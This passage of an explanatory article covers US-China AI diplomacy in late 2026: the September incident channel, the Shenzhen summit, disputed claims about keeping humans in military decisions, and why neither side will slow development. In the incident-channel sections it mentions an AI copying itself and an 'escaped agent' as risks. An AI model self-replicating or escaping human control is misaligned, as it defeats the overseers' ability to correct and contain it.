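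The September texts are good evidence that both governments want to hear about each other's accidents, but weaker evidence that fear of a common loss brought the governments together. The AI items came in a package with lower tariffs and a longer trade truce. Both presidents also wanted something to announce, and a telephone line is an easy way to provide it.

### What happened in Shenzhen

On 10 November, before the presidents' next meeting in Shenzhen, China, Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He also mentioned "keeping human judgment firmly in command" and a direct channel for alerts, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such exchanges would come close to the top of the table. But Bessent,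 an American official, was describing what he expected, and the Chinese government had not promised such exchanges in September.

Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication to guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua, China's state news agency (reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). The official Chinese account also said that both sides promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Neither statement described anything that the other government could check.

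The Americans made the most specific claims the next day. Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That would extend the Lima promise well beyond nuclear weapons. But VOA found that no written statement released after the talks included it. Until both governments publish the same words, the agreement is best treated as Bessent's account of a conversation. Nobody has said what counts as a major operation, or whether approving a machine's plan is enough human involvement.

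Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", because superintelligence "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of the guardrails and no timeline for negotiating them. The announcement was still a change for Trump, who had resisted regulation on the grounds that it would help China.

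It is unclear whether the November round of the AI dialogue took place. The presidents discussed AI, but that is different from a meeting of officials and technical experts. The Chinese Commerce Ministry announced that the Board of Trade had held its first meeting by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, but there is no comparably clear record of an AI dialogue session.

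### What the incident channel still lacks

The September agreement gave no starting date for the channel, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes. The details were still to come on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

The governments have not said publicly what counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether it would include a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI, or a market crash. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the two kinds to consider were accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks. Accidents are much easier to report. No government will use the channel to announce its own attack, but a government that has been attacked might use it to ask whether the other side was responsible.

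It is also unclear who would answer. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told VOA that the channel would probably need its own technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutions. Bessent's Treasury has done much of the American negotiating, but its trade negotiators may not know what to ask about an AI that is copying itself. Sisson thinks news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both presidents quickly, so the staff would also need a way to contact them at any hour.

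Governments can only share incidents they know about. Triolo points out that both countries would need to require their large AI companies to report serious incidents at home before they could agree on when to tell each other. Even an instant hotline between Washington and Beijing would not stop a company from waiting weeks to report a breach, as OpenAI did in Australia.

Finally, both sides have to keep using the channel when relations are bad. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Triolo thinks an AI channel could be useful in such a period, but its survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. At the September summit, the two sides also promised to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. If officials keep the AI channel separate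 from the military one, they may be able to warn each other about an escaped agent even when the militaries are not speaking.

### Why neither side agreed to slow down

After the September summit, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it was leading China by at least a year and he was "not looking to open it up" (quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). He thought China wanted to stop American progress so that it could catch up.

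A freeze that both sides obeyed would preserve the American lead. China could catch up only by cheating, so Trump's objection is partly about verification. Chris McGuire, a former American official at the Council on Foreign Relations, says China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA. Chinese leaders who believe this will not want a freeze that keeps them behind.

The United States can also slow China without slowing itself. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it restricted China's remote access to advanced chips and servers, and the Chinese government objected. Washington may prefer such one-sided limits to mutual ones, but they make it harder for Beijing to believe that American safety proposals are only about safety.

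Both governments still fear each other's AI as well as runaway AI. Bessent said after Shenzhen that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. He described the agreement on human involvement as unrelated to competition. He may be right that the two governments can agree on human involvement while they race to build better AI. But a promise to keep people in charge of military operations does not make either country train its next model more slowly or more carefully.

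Trump said at the Shenzhen summit that AI was "almost completely good", though "we have to be careful". He opposed any "globalist regulation" that might stifle it. An agreement between two governments need not be globalist, and a president who thinks AI may be too powerful might eventually accept some limits. Kyle Chan told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead made him freer to hold talks, but that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". McGuire thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.
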